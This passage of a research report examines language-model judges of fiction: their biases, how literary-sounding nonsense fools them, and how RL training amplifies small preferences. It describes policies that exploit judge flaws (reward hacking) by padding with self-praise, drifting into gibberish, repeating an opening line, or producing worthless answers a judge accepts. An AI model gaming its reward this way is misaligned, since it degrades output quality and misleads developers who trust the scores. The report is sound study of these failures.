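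Another possible explanation is that the judge was stricter than human readers about mistakes. People who post stories on a forum make typing errors, change tense by accident and stop before the ending works, whereas commercial models seldom do. For fluency, the judge gave the machine stories a perfect 5.00 and the human stories 4.43, while people gave them 3.63 and 3.44 respectively.

Many of the readers may never have seen those slips, because about 91% were native Italian speakers and could read each story in English or Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, and it probably repaired grammar and smoothed out awkward sentences in the process. Anyone who read a human story in Italian was therefore rating a plot by a person but prose by a model, which would make the two sets of stories look more alike. The judge probably read the English originals, in which case it scored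 different text from what many people read.

The readers also ranged from professors and students to people with no connection to universities, so the similar averages could hide opposite tastes, as they would have in the cue-word study.

None of this removes the gap on novelty, but it makes the comparison less clean than a blind design suggests. The comparison also tested only one judge, which was older than the models whose stories it scored. Judges built on the strongest models of late 2026 may not have the same preference, or may have it to a different degree.

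Language-model judges that are told who wrote a text can favor writing labeled as human-written, as they did in Haverals and Martin's experiments. Removing the labels eliminates that bias, but the judges may still prefer machine prose.

### What the judge counted as creative

Tutone and colleagues also checked whether the judge ranked the human stories in the same order as readers did. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two raters order every pair of stories the same way, 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on, and −1 if they disagree on every pair. Tau was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Without ties, those figures would mean that the judge and the readers agreed on roughly two-thirds, three-fifths and half of the pairs.

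Each story had only about two human ratings, so the human scores were unreliable. That would lower agreement between human and model scores on every quality, so it explains the difference between elaboration and surprise only if readers also disagree with one another more about surprise. They may well, because whether a twist surprises you depends on how many similar stories you have read. A tau of 0.01 on 100 stories is also compatible with weak agreement, so the researchers go too far in calling the result for surprise strong evidence of a fundamental mismatch.

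The team then compared the creativity scores with scores for the other qualities. People's creativity scores correlated most closely with their scores for novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity. The judge's creativity scores correlated most closely with its scores for elaboration, and not at all with its scores for surprise. The researchers interpret this to mean that the judge treats visible detail as a sign of imagination, while people look for new ideas.

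That interpretation fits the cue-word study, in which LLM judges gave higher ratings to stories with more varied vocabularies. But the evidence here is weak, again because of the ceiling on scores. Every machine story scored 5 for both creativity and elaboration, so the correlation between them depends entirely on the few human stories that scored lower. Those may have been short, undeveloped posts that deserved low marks for both.

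### Measures that need no judge

Tutone and colleagues tested seven automatic measures of originality on the same stories, which a developer might prefer to a language model if the model is an unreliable judge. Most of the measures' correlations with people's ratings fell between −0.2 and 0.2.

The Creativity Index measures how much of a story's wording is new compared with text on the web. For each length from 5 to 12 words, a program finds the share of the story's words that aren't part of any sequence of at least that length found in a web collection of about 1.4 trillion tokens, then adds up the eight shares. If a story opens with "It was a dark and stormy night", those seven words count as borrowed at lengths 5, 6 and 7, and as new from length 8 onwards unless the phrase and the word after it also appear together in the collection.

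The index correlated at only 0.07 with people's ratings of creativity, and at no more than 0.11 with their ratings of any of the other ten qualities. That makes sense because it measures how unusual the wording is, regardless of whether the plot or ideas are new.

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a language model finds a text. The model reads the text one token at a time and assigns a probability to each token that actually comes next:

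Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln P(token i, given the tokens before it))

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Researchers sometimes use perplexity as a proxy for surprise, on the theory that creative writing is hard to predict. But people gave slightly lower ratings to stories with higher perplexity. The correlations were weak, with the strongest being −0.23 for effectiveness and −0.21 for elaboration.

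The judge's scores also fell as perplexity rose, on all 11 qualities, and the correlations were strongest for originality and novelty. Stories that were harder for a language model to predict therefore tended to get lower marks for originality, the reverse of what one would hope. Some of this reflects the judge's preference for machine stories, which are usually easier to predict. Among the machine stories alone, the correlation was very weakly positive. Among the human stories it was still negative, but the judge may also have been penalising errors, since misspelled words and muddled sentences raise perplexity as fresh images do.

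The other measures did no better. People tended to give lower ratings to stories whose sentences differed more in meaning, perhaps because those stories wandered. The strongest positive correlation, 0.29, was between elaboration and how far a program could compress a story's sequence of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. Tutone and colleagues suggest that descriptive writing repeats its sentence patterns. But longer files generally compress better, so the measure may simply reflect length.

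These results are a good reason not to reward a policy for rare phrases or unpredictable words, but they are weaker evidence about automatic measures of originality in general. All seven measures except the Creativity Index score each story in isolation, and the Creativity Index compares only wording. In the cue-word study, the measure that best predicted experts' ratings compared stories with one another.

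### A street scene turned into nonsense

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested judges more directly by making a text worse and checking whether its score went up. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, describes the method. Heilig began with three plain sentences in which a man walks down a street, it rains, and the man sees a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions, using words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked OpenAI's models to rate each one out of 10 for literary quality.

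The most extreme versions made almost no sense. In one, "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash" and photons whispered prayers, but the models still rated it highly. Heilig repeated the tests many times on models from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4, the newest available in March 2026. He found that they consistently rated nonsense higher, even with reasoning turned on.

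Heilig also inserted nonsense into arguments and asked the models to evaluate them. The nonsense raised some evaluations and lowered others, so it affects more than judgments of taste. He warns that a preference like this could pass from one version to the next because developers increasingly use language models to judge other models' work.

After Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025, GPT began to describe some of his test phrases as a "literary experiment". He suspects that someone at OpenAI had trained it to recognise them. If so, the training did not remove the preference, since GPT-5.4 still gave high ratings to nonsense.

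Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge who was not involved in the tests, accepts that they reveal a way to bypass a model's judgement. He doubts that people are very different, because he thinks almost any form of intelligence will have blind spots. A literary hoax offers some support for his view. In 1944, the Australian magazine *Angry Penguins* published the poems of "Ern Malley", which James McAuley and Harold Stewart had written as deliberate nonsense to fool its editor. Some readers have admired the poems ever since, even knowing about the hoax.

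Shevlin's objection would be easier to assess if ordinary readers and editors had rated the same sentences. The models' preference may also be less silly than it looks, because the starting text, "It was raining", has almost no literary quality to reward, while the nonsense at least resembles a modernist poem. A human reader who had to score both out of 10 might hesitate. The Star gives no scores, so it is hard to tell whether the models slightly preferred the nonsense or rated it as brilliant.

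But even if people are just as easy to fool, fooling a judge used in training can do more harm than fooling an editor into publishing a few bad poems, because high scores for nonsense can train the policy to write more of it. Shevlin makes a similar point about processes with little human oversight, such as an academic journal that uses language models to review submissions. He says this effect leaves them "ripe for exploitation".

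*Which stylistic features fool* (2026) offers some evidence of a related preference in that setting. It examines how ChatGPT scores research quality from abstracts. The results suggest that ChatGPT is more likely than human experts to reward complicated language, and that in many fields it may favour longer and less readable abstracts. The study didn't test cause and effect, and difficult research may need difficult language.

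### Famous passages with the style removed

In *What is Good?*, an experiment from Uppsala University, Moëll (2026) had two reasoning models score well-known literary passages, both intact and with one feature damaged at a time. Simplifying the words hardly changed the scores, which seems to be evidence against the view that judges mainly like impressive words.

The passages were from Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Gabriel García Márquez's *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway*, F. Scott Fitzgerald's *The Great Gatsby* and George Orwell's *1984*. The originals scored 9 or 10 out of 10. The table shows the average drop in score for each kind of damage. DeepSeek R1 judged each version five times, and Alibaba's QwQ model judged each once.

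| Change | What it involved | Loss, DeepSeek R1 | Loss, QwQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Common synonyms, such as "mean" for "spiteful" | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Imagery | No metaphors or sensory detail | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Rhythm | Short sentences of uniform length | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Voice | Neutral prose without the author's personality | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Structure | Simpler, more fragmented sentences | 2.78 | 3.20 |
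| Everything | All five changes together | 5.64 | 3.80 |

The score changes vary widely by author, which the averages don't show. With DeepSeek R1, a generic voice lowered Woolf's score by 5.7 points and Orwell's by only 0.4. Flattening the rhythm lowered Fitzgerald's score by 5.4 points and Morrison's by 0.2, presumably because the opening of *Beloved* already consists of short sentences. A judge that counted long words, or applied one formula to every author, would not have produced this pattern.

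DeepSeek R1 is another judge whose stated reasons were a poor guide to its scores. Its explanations often praised precise vocabulary and word choice, but its scores barely depended on either.

The comparison between features is not entirely fair because the edits changed different amounts of text. Swapping a few words for synonyms leaves most of a passage intact, while rewriting it in a neutral voice changes nearly every phrase. This may explain part of the difference between 0.41 and 2.34. The categories also overlap, since the changes to rhythm and to structure both break long sentences into short ones. No people rated the damaged versions, so it isn't known whether readers would have been harsher or more lenient about vocabulary than the models were.

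In a separate test, Moëll asked the models to sort 30 texts into six tiers, from literary fiction down through prestige journalism, news, blogs and social media to posts from the anonymous forum 4chan. DeepSeek R1 placed 24 of the 30 correctly in its first run and averaged 79% over five runs. QwQ averaged 66%, and guessing would give 17%. The tiers are also different genres, so these scores may not reflect judgments of writing quality. A model can tell a wire report about the Federal Reserve from a 4chan post by its format.

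### The problem of recognised classics

A larger difficulty is that the judge could identify some of the texts. In its reasoning, DeepSeek R1 named the author or the work for six of the 30 texts, including four of the five literary ones. It placed Orwell's essay "Shooting an Elephant" in the literary tier instead of with the journalism, after writing that it had recognised Orwell's work immediately. The four novels it named averaged 9.5, while James Baldwin's *Giovanni's Room*, which it didn't name, got 8.

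People can be influenced in the same way. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) reports experiments in which readers found identical metaphors more meaningful when they believed a famous poet, rather than a computer program, had written them. But a bonus for fame is useless at best in a reward model, because no draft a policy writes will be a famous book.

Moëll argues that recognition can't fully explain the scores, because a judge that rewarded *Beloved* only for being a famous novel would still have scored the damaged version highly. But the damage may also have made the passages harder to recognise. Someone who knows the novel will still identify the version with simpler vocabulary, "124 was mean. Full of a baby's anger", but a passage of Woolf rewritten in generic prose could be by anyone. If fame raised the scores, the changes that disguised a passage best would have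 lowered them most, and the results would look much like those of a judge that responds to voice but not to vocabulary.

To separate fame from quality, Moëll wrote five new passages in the styles of the literary authors, with different characters and settings. Over five runs, DeepSeek R1 gave the originals an average of 9.3 and the imitations 7.8. Moëll acknowledges that the imitations were worse, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to fame.

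The imitation of Morrison, in which a barn remembers and holds the weight of every scream, averaged 9.0, about the same as *Beloved*. The imitation of Kazuo Ishiguro averaged 5.8, although the passage from *Never Let Me Go* had scored 9. Ishiguro's narrators speak plainly and leave a great deal unsaid. Perhaps the judge gave plain prose a high mark only when it could identify the author as a Nobel laureate. A single pair of imitations can't establish that, and the Ishiguro imitation may have been the weaker of the two, but the explanation fits the taste that Heilig describes.

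### How both results can hold

Heilig's starting text looks much like the final text in the Uppsala experiment. After all five changes, the opening of *Beloved* became "The house was bad. It had bad feelings. The women knew." In Heilig's text, a man walks down the street, it rains, and he sees a camera. The Uppsala experiment lowered the scores by reducing rich prose to short, flat statements, while Heilig raised them by making such statements richer. A judge that dislikes the flat style would produce both results.

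The finding about vocabulary is also compatible with Heilig's. Replacing "spiteful" with "mean" changes a word but keeps the sentence's structure and meaning. Heilig's extreme versions mixed the vocabulary of several genres and also replaced ordinary sentences with strings of fragments. Their high scores may be due as much to that structure as to the strange words. The two researchers also tested different models, so DeepSeek R1 might have given the whispering photons a lower score than GPT-5 did.

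Every damaged version in the Uppsala experiment still meant roughly what the original meant. The experiment never kept the style and removed the meaning, so a judge could have passed by noticing that Woolf's sentences wind and double back, without following what Mrs Dalloway was thinking. Such a judge would be sensitive to style, as Moëll found, and would also reward text with a literary style and no meaning, as Heilig found.

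Before using a judge in training, a developer could test whether it scores style alone. The developer would take passages by good but little-known writers, keep their sentence structures and rhythms, and replace the content words until the passages no longer make sense. Readers' ratings should then fall sharply. If the judge's scores don't change, it has been scoring only the style, and training a policy against it would do little to keep the policy's stories intelligible.

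## How does a judge's preference pass into the model trained on it?

A judge that slightly prefers neat endings does little harm when it scores one story. But training applies that preference to thousands of drafts and adjusts the policy after each batch, so the policy can learn to end nearly every story neatly. The size of this effect depends largely on how strictly the developer limits the policy's drift from the model it started from.

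### The training objective

A developer usually wants the policy to score well but also to stay close to the starting model, which already writes fluent prose. The standard objective combines the two:

average score − β × KL(policy, starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. It is the logarithm of how many times more probable a text has become than it was under the starting model, averaged over the texts the policy writes. An unchanged policy has a KL divergence of 0. The developer chooses β, which sets how large the penalty is for a given divergence.

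This problem has an exact solution, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one text to another can't raise the total. That requires score − β × ln(new probability / old probability) to be the same for every text. Rearranging gives:

new probability = old probability × exp(score / β) / Z

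Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies the starting model's probability for each text by a factor that grows exponentially with the text's score. As in the Bradley–Terry model, only the gaps between scores matter, and a low β magnifies their effect.

Real training runs only approximate this solution, so it is better suited to predicting which way a model's behaviour will drift than to predicting exact percentages. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses it to predict the direction of drift.

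### From a small preference to a uniform style

In an invented example, a model ends 50% of its stories with a neat epiphany, 40% with an open ending and 10% with a strange one. The judge scores these endings 8, 7.5 and 6.5, and nothing else about a story affects its score. The table shows what the formula predicts for two values of β, and what best-of-N would do with the same judge.

| Ending | Score | Before | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | Best of 2 | Best of 8 |
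|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epiphany | 8 | 50% | 77% | 99.5% | 75% | 99.6% |
| Open | 7.5 | 40% | 23% | 0.5% | 24% | 0.4% |
| Strange | 6.5 | 10% | 1% | under 0.001% | 1% | under 0.001% |

The epiphany scores half a point higher than the open ending. With β at 0.5, that lead multiplies the epiphany's frequency relative to the open ending by exp(0.5/0.5), or about 2.7, and with β at 0.1 by exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148. At the lower setting, the model loses nearly all its variety, while its average score rises by only about a third of a point, from 7.65 to almost exactly 8.

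This can happen even when the judge is right. If the scores came from a Bradley–Terry model, a half-point gap would mean that 62% of readers preferred the epiphany to the open ending. The other 38% would now get the ending they like in about one of every 190 stories. Even a reward model that matched its labellers perfectly would pass on their preference in this exaggerated form. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes this point about annotators' preference for conventional text.

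*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that with a weak penalty, the training objective itself often specifies a narrow range of outputs, so a model's stories can start to look alike even when the algorithm is working correctly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards sameness to maximising the average score, which the penalty only counteracts. With no penalty, the best policy in the example would write only epiphanies. Any penalty keeps every ending possible, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves for penalties of this kind, but with β at 0.1 the strange ending would appear about once in 16 million stories.

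Developers often choose weak penalties. In their story-writing runs, Raychev and colleagues used online DPO, in which β plays the same role. They set β to 0.02 in most runs and tried values from 0.1 down to 0.002. At 0.02, the formula predicts almost no open endings, although a real run would stop long before reaching that point.

GRPO can make a judge's slight preference for epiphanies affect training as much as a strong dislike of open endings, because the usual version divides the scores by their spread within the group. If four of eight drafts score 8 and the other four score 7.5, they receive +1 and −1, just as they would if the scores were 8 and 2.

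Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result that applies to any trait, though they were studying sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user's false beliefs. A trait spreads if the texts that have it get a higher average value of exp(score / β) than the texts that lack it. When the penalty β is large, this is close to comparing average scores. When β is small, a few texts with very high scores can outweigh the rest, so a trait can spread even if the texts that have it score lower on average.

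The formula does not favour familiar writing. If the judge could recognise the few strange endings that were brilliant and scored them far above everything else, training would make the model write more endings like those instead.

### What best-of-N does

Best-of-N can shift the output just as far without changing the model. In the example, the judge's pick from two drafts lacks an epiphany only when both drafts lack one, which happens 25% of the time. With eight drafts, that falls to once in 256 times. The size of the score gap makes no difference here either, since the judge would pick the same draft if the scores were 8 and 7.99. The effect would be weaker with real stories, because the judge also responds to other features of the draft.

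Best-of-N and reinforcement learning differ mainly in how far they can move the output from what the starting model would write. Best-of-N only chooses among N drafts from the starting model, so its KL divergence from that model is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for 16 drafts and only about 10 for 60,000. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy produced by the previous one, so the policy can eventually write texts that the starting model would almost never have written.

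### When a higher score means a worse text

A judge's score can keep rising while the texts get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure it carefully. They used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human readers, because collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the large one. They then trained policies against the smaller models, and also ran best-of-N with them, while tracking how the large model scored the results.

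The large model's score rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. For best-of-N, the true score followed the curve d × (a − b × d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using up to 1,000 drafts per prompt, and it still held at up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed or softened the fall. A KL penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping training early.

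Gao and colleagues distinguish several causes of the gap between score and quality, two of which matter most here. One is random error. When a developer keeps the highest-scoring drafts, some of them scored well by luck, so quality still improves, but by less than the score does. The other is that the policy begins to write texts unlike any that the reward model learned from, and they attribute the fall in quality mainly to this.

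A judge can be right about most human stories and still fail when used to train a model. Suppose stories with a few fresh similes tend to win more votes on a writing forum. A reward model could learn that similes are good and be right about nearly every story there, because nobody on the forum puts one in every sentence. A policy can put one in every sentence, and no preference pair in the reward model's training data shows that this is too many. Raychev and colleagues give a similar warning about their own reference judge, even though it agreed with Reddit's votes on 79% of held-out pairs.

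*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same problem in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. The curve was similar, with GPT-4 judging the outputs in place of human readers, and correcting for length did not eliminate the problem.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out that the gain in true quality grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence from the starting model or the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons, whichever is smaller. Beyond a certain divergence, further training brings no real improvement unless the developer collects more comparisons. But the returns diminish steeply, and going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the ceiling by only about 40%. The law fitted well in experiments with up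 to 300,000 comparisons.

That is discouraging for anyone hoping to train on expert labels, which are scarce. However, Aouad and colleagues used general chatbot prompts and again treated a large reward model's score as the "true" quality. Neither study measures how far such a model's scores differ from human readers' judgments, and in fiction that gap may be the larger problem.

### Which flaws training finds first

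A judge may have dozens of flaws, and a policy won't exploit all of them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which flaw a policy would exploit first. They trained a small model on mathematics problems with a language model as the judge. Some judges accepted worthless answers, such as a single curly bracket. For each kind of worthless answer, the researchers multiplied how often the policy produced it before training by how often the judge accepted it. The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the kind of answer it exploited first always had the highest product. The kind that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those 12 runs.

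The researchers had to plant the worthless answers in the model's earlier training because it almost never produced them unprompted, and training can only reinforce what the policy actually writes. Mathematics is very different from fiction, but this limit should apply to both. A story judge that overrates neat epiphanies is then a more immediate danger than one that overrates nonsense, because models write epiphanies very often.

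The rarer flaw can still overtake the more common one later. Suppose the model in the invented example also writes a nonsense ending once in 10,000 stories, and the judge gives it 9.5. With β at 0.5, the formula raises the share of nonsense endings to 0.3%. With β at 0.1, it raises their share to more than 99%. Lyu and colleagues saw something similar in several runs, where the first pattern later gave way to one that the judge accepted more often. A developer who stops checking once the first bad habit is under control could miss the second.

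### How a preference outlives one model

A model can also pick up a judge's preference without being trained against that judge. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a clear case. After the release of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76% of the datasets OpenAI checked, that reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy setting produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but two-thirds of the mentions of "goblin".

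The habit then spread to answers written without the Nerdy setting, where mentions of goblins rose during training by almost the same proportion as they did with it. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for further training, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the examples used for GPT-5.5. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI had removed the reward by then, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause.

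Something like this may explain why different companies' models tell such similar stories. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI for 20,000 stories in all. At least one of just 11 words, including "Elias", "Elara" and "lighthouse", appeared in 88% of them. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the stories as in contemporary novels.

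Only the Allen Institute publishes its training data, so Hamilton and Mimno searched that data. About 4% of the stories used in the later stages of training contained at least one of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the examples for imitation, 8.0% in the preference pairs and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that all four developers probably used some of the same preference data.

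That is plausible but unproven, since the other three companies' data are private. Hamilton and Mimno also counted only the preferred text in each pair. If the rejected texts mentioned lighthouses just as often, the labels didn't favour lighthouses, and the words may have come from whichever model wrote both texts. Researchers disagree about when the variety disappears. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work that attributes the loss to preference training, while *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites work in which some families of models lose most of their variety earlier, when they are trained to imitate examples.

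A habit that a model inherits from its judge could be harder to detect when all the models involved come from the same family. Raychev and colleagues built their policies, training judges and reference judge from the Qwen3 family. If every Qwen3 model shares a blind spot, none of those judges would reveal it.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested whether the training that makes a model's stories more predictable also makes the model prefer predictable stories when it judges. The researchers had two families of seven-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, write and judge stories at every stage of training. The stories did become more predictable. Scored by the other family's untrained model, OLMo-2's later stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per word fragment than its early ones, and Zephyr's were about 24% less surprising. But when the models judged which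 of two stories was better, their preference for the more predictable one hardly changed. The best estimates of the increase were all below one percentage point, and the upper limit was about five points even for the pairs that differed most.

This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, though it comes from only ten prompts and two small, fairly old model families. Each judge also read only the other family's stories, so the experiment couldn't detect a judge's preference for its own family's style. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite earlier research that found judges favour related models.

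Training damaged the judges in another way. When asked which text was "more creative", one Zephyr judge preferred a story's words in random order to the story itself 87% of the time. When asked which was "better", the same judge chose the intact story 88% of the time. A developer who wants to reward creativity might put the word "creative" in the prompt, and a small judge could then reward gibberish.

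Developers can remove inherited habits once they notice them. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) treats the em dash as a mark of how each company trains its models. Llama models produce no em dashes, and OpenAI had cut them to a low rate by GPT-5.4. A program can count em dashes and goblins, but a habit of ending stories with neat epiphanies is much harder to filter out, because someone first has to read enough of the stories to notice it.

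## What happened when models were trained to please story judges?

Raychev and colleagues found that training against the less accurate kind of story judge usually produced the higher-rated model, the opposite of what one would expect. But another language model did the rating, and no person read the stories. Several companies also report clear gains from training models against story judges, though how much those gains mean depends largely on who judged the results.

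### From Reddit votes to a trained policy

Raychev and colleagues first trained a reference judge with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 of *LitBench*'s story pairs, which reflect Reddit users' preferences. They used it to label about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories, then trained smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they used the smaller judges to train policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

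Each step loses some of the original signal. The reference judge matched 79% of Reddit users' votes, and a four-billion-parameter judge matched 83% of the reference judge's labels. If the two judges' errors were unrelated, the smaller judge would match only about 69% of the votes.

During training, the small judge compared each pair of the policy's stories in both orders, and the team dropped the pair if the two verdicts cancelled out. They saved a sample of the policy's stories every ten steps and had the reference judge compare samples from different runs. They then converted the reference judge's verdicts into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison.

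### Accurate judges and weaker policies

Some of the small judges gave only a verdict and were trained to imitate the reference judge's labels. The rest reasoned first and were trained with rewards for correct verdicts. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained by the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak rating. The average lead was 126 points, which means the reference judge would choose the verdict-only policy's story about 67% of the time.

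The smallest policy was the exception, and in three of the eight settings the difference could be due to chance. Raychev and colleagues also appear to have trained each policy only once, so a repeat could change some of the results. The experiment doesn't show that reasoning itself was the problem, because the judges that reasoned were also trained differently from those that didn't.

A comparison between versions of a single judge supports the same conclusion. The team saved a reasoning judge at several stages of its training and used each version to train a policy. The version that was 79.2% accurate trained a better policy than a later version that was 82.3% accurate. The extra training made the judge agree more often with the labels on human stories, but apparently didn't make it more useful for judging a policy's drafts.

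Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more of their gains as training continued. In one run, the reference judge's rating of a policy peaked at 803 and fell to 501 over the next 140 steps, while the training judge's rating kept rising. The reference judge would have preferred the earlier policy to the later one about 85% of the time. The largest policy peaked earliest, after about 130 of 460 steps, perhaps because a more capable model finds a judge's weaknesses sooner.

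Accuracy can mislead in this way because it counts all of a judge's errors equally. Errors on a few unusual stories do little damage if the policy never writes any like them, but a judge that wrongly rewards a habit the policy already has will reinforce it at every step. The policy also trains on a different selection of stories under each judge, because pairs with conflicting verdicts are dropped.

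Jia and colleagues at Alibaba found a similar mismatch. Their scalar reward model, trained on about 200,000 preference pairs, picked the preferred text in 64.7% of creative-writing pairs. Their pairwise generative model, trained on about 10,000, did so in 57.5%. They had also stopped its training early because the method was discarding more than 95% of the examples. But the policy trained against the pairwise model scored 3.84 on Alibaba's own test, compared with 2.83 for the policy trained against the scalar model.

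The storytelling project by Li and colleagues, also at Alibaba, is a counterexample. Their reasoning judge agreed with screenwriters far more often than their scalar model did, and the scalar model was little better than guessing. They trained one policy against each with the same method, and human annotators preferred the reasoning judge's policy 62.7% of the time, presumably because the scalar model's scores gave its policy little useful signal. Accuracy probably matters a great deal when a judge is close to guessing, but above that level, a few points of accuracy may matter less than whether the policy can exploit the judge's errors.

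### What the policies learned to write

In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, the policy trained by the verdict-only judge, at its peak, began 94% of its stories with the same line, even though the prompts differed and the instructions asked for "an original short story". The team doesn't quote the line. The policy trained by the reasoning judge in that setting repeated whole lines less often, but the team saw styles converge with both kinds of judge.

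Because of how the judge compared stories, even a slight preference for the line could produce this result. Early in training, drafts with the line would beat drafts without it, and the line would spread, as the formula for amplified preferences predicts. Once nearly every draft had it, both stories in a pair would begin the same way, and the opening would no longer affect the verdict. The judge only compared stories written for the same prompt, so nothing in training penalised repeating the line across prompts.

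The scalar reward model in Jia and colleagues' experiment encouraged padding, including the self-praise described earlier. The policy trained against it wrote texts with an average length of 1,872, of which 417 was needless explanation (they give no unit). The policy trained against the pairwise model averaged 1,292, of which 58 was explanation. A model trained only to imitate examples averaged 1,251, of which 125 was explanation. The scalar reward appears to have increased the self-praise, while the pairwise reward kept it below the imitation-only model's level.

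Jia and colleagues also noticed early on that some texts from the scalar run had turned into largely unreadable gibberish, a worse problem than padding. The human preferences used to fit the reward model presumably included no comparisons of gibberish with prose, so its scores for gibberish meant little.

Tencent's writing project had a milder version of the problem. In *RLMR*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained one policy only against a scalar model of writing quality, and its texts grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average. It reached the highest reward of any policy they trained, but its accuracy on a test of following checkable instructions, such as word limits, fell from 83.4% to 80.4%.

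### Rewards designed to resist padding

The pairwise judge at Alibaba reads the request and two texts. It writes criteria suited to that request, criticises both texts against them, and scores each from 0 to 10. During the judge's training, a correct verdict received full reward only if the preferred text led by at least two points. A correct verdict with a half-point lead received a quarter as much, which pushed the judge to give the two texts clearly different scores.

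When training the writing model, Jia and colleagues compared each draft with a random one from the same group. The random draft may be unusually good or bad, or may contain a superficial feature that the judge weights too heavily. They therefore discarded a prompt if the results were too lopsided, which in a group of 16 drafts meant that at least 13 received the same mark.

This design could resist padding for three reasons. The judge compares a padded text with a plain one, its written criteria may draw attention to the padding, and the policy gets no more reward for a large win than for a narrow one. Jia and colleagues changed the judge and the training method together, so their experiment can't show which feature mattered.

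Liao and colleagues added a separate check for instructions. They give the example of an advertising slogan that must start with "X" and contain at most 15 words. A slogan that obeys both rules scores 8.9 for writing, and one that breaks them scores 9.0, so a reward for writing alone favours the wrong slogan. Their solution is to subtract a penalty from any draft that breaks a rule, and to make the penalty just large enough to put the draft below the group's average:

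penalty = (n × highest score among rule-breaking drafts + n × margin − sum of all scores) / (n − k)

Here n is the number of drafts, k is how many broke a rule, and the margin is how far below the average each rule-breaking draft must score. In their worked example, three drafts score 19 in total, the one that broke a rule scored 8, and the margin is 1. The penalty is (24 + 3 − 19) / 2, or 4. It lowers the rule-breaking draft's score to 4 and the average to 5, so GRPO makes that draft less probable, even if it reads well.

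*UniCreative*, from Baidu, combined a pairwise judge with fixed rules. A draft earns +2 if the judge prefers it to another draft from its group and −2 if not. It loses 5 points if it is long and written without a plan, or short and written with one, and up to 5 more if its length is wrong. The rules outweigh the judge's opinion of the writing, since a draft that wins its comparison but breaks only the planning rule scores −3, while a losing draft that follows both rules scores −2.

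Penalties like these can stop a policy from raising its reward by writing too much or ignoring the request. But they work only for faults that the developer has anticipated and that a program or another model can detect, and none of them would have penalised stories that shared an opening line.

### Who judged the results?

For each project, the table shows the result most directly related to its reward, and who or what judged that result. The row for Jia and colleagues describes a second policy, Writing-R1, which started from a model that had already learned to write by imitation.

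| Project | Reward | Reported result | Final judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raychev and colleagues | Verdict-only judge or reasoning judge | Verdict-only judge trained the higher-rated policy in 7 of 8 settings | A language model trained on Reddit votes |
| Jia and colleagues | Pairwise generative model | Better than the scalar-trained policy on 28 prompts, worse on 18, level on 120 | People, not described further |
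| Li and colleagues | Reasoning judge | Won 72% of comparisons with the same model before reward training, lost 18% | Annotators of unstated expertise |
| Liao and colleagues | Writing score with penalties for broken rules | Won 45.5% of comparisons with a policy trained on the writing score alone | People rating usefulness |
| *UniCreative* | Pairwise judge with rules for planning and length | Score on a writing benchmark rose from 77.1 to 82.4 | A language model |

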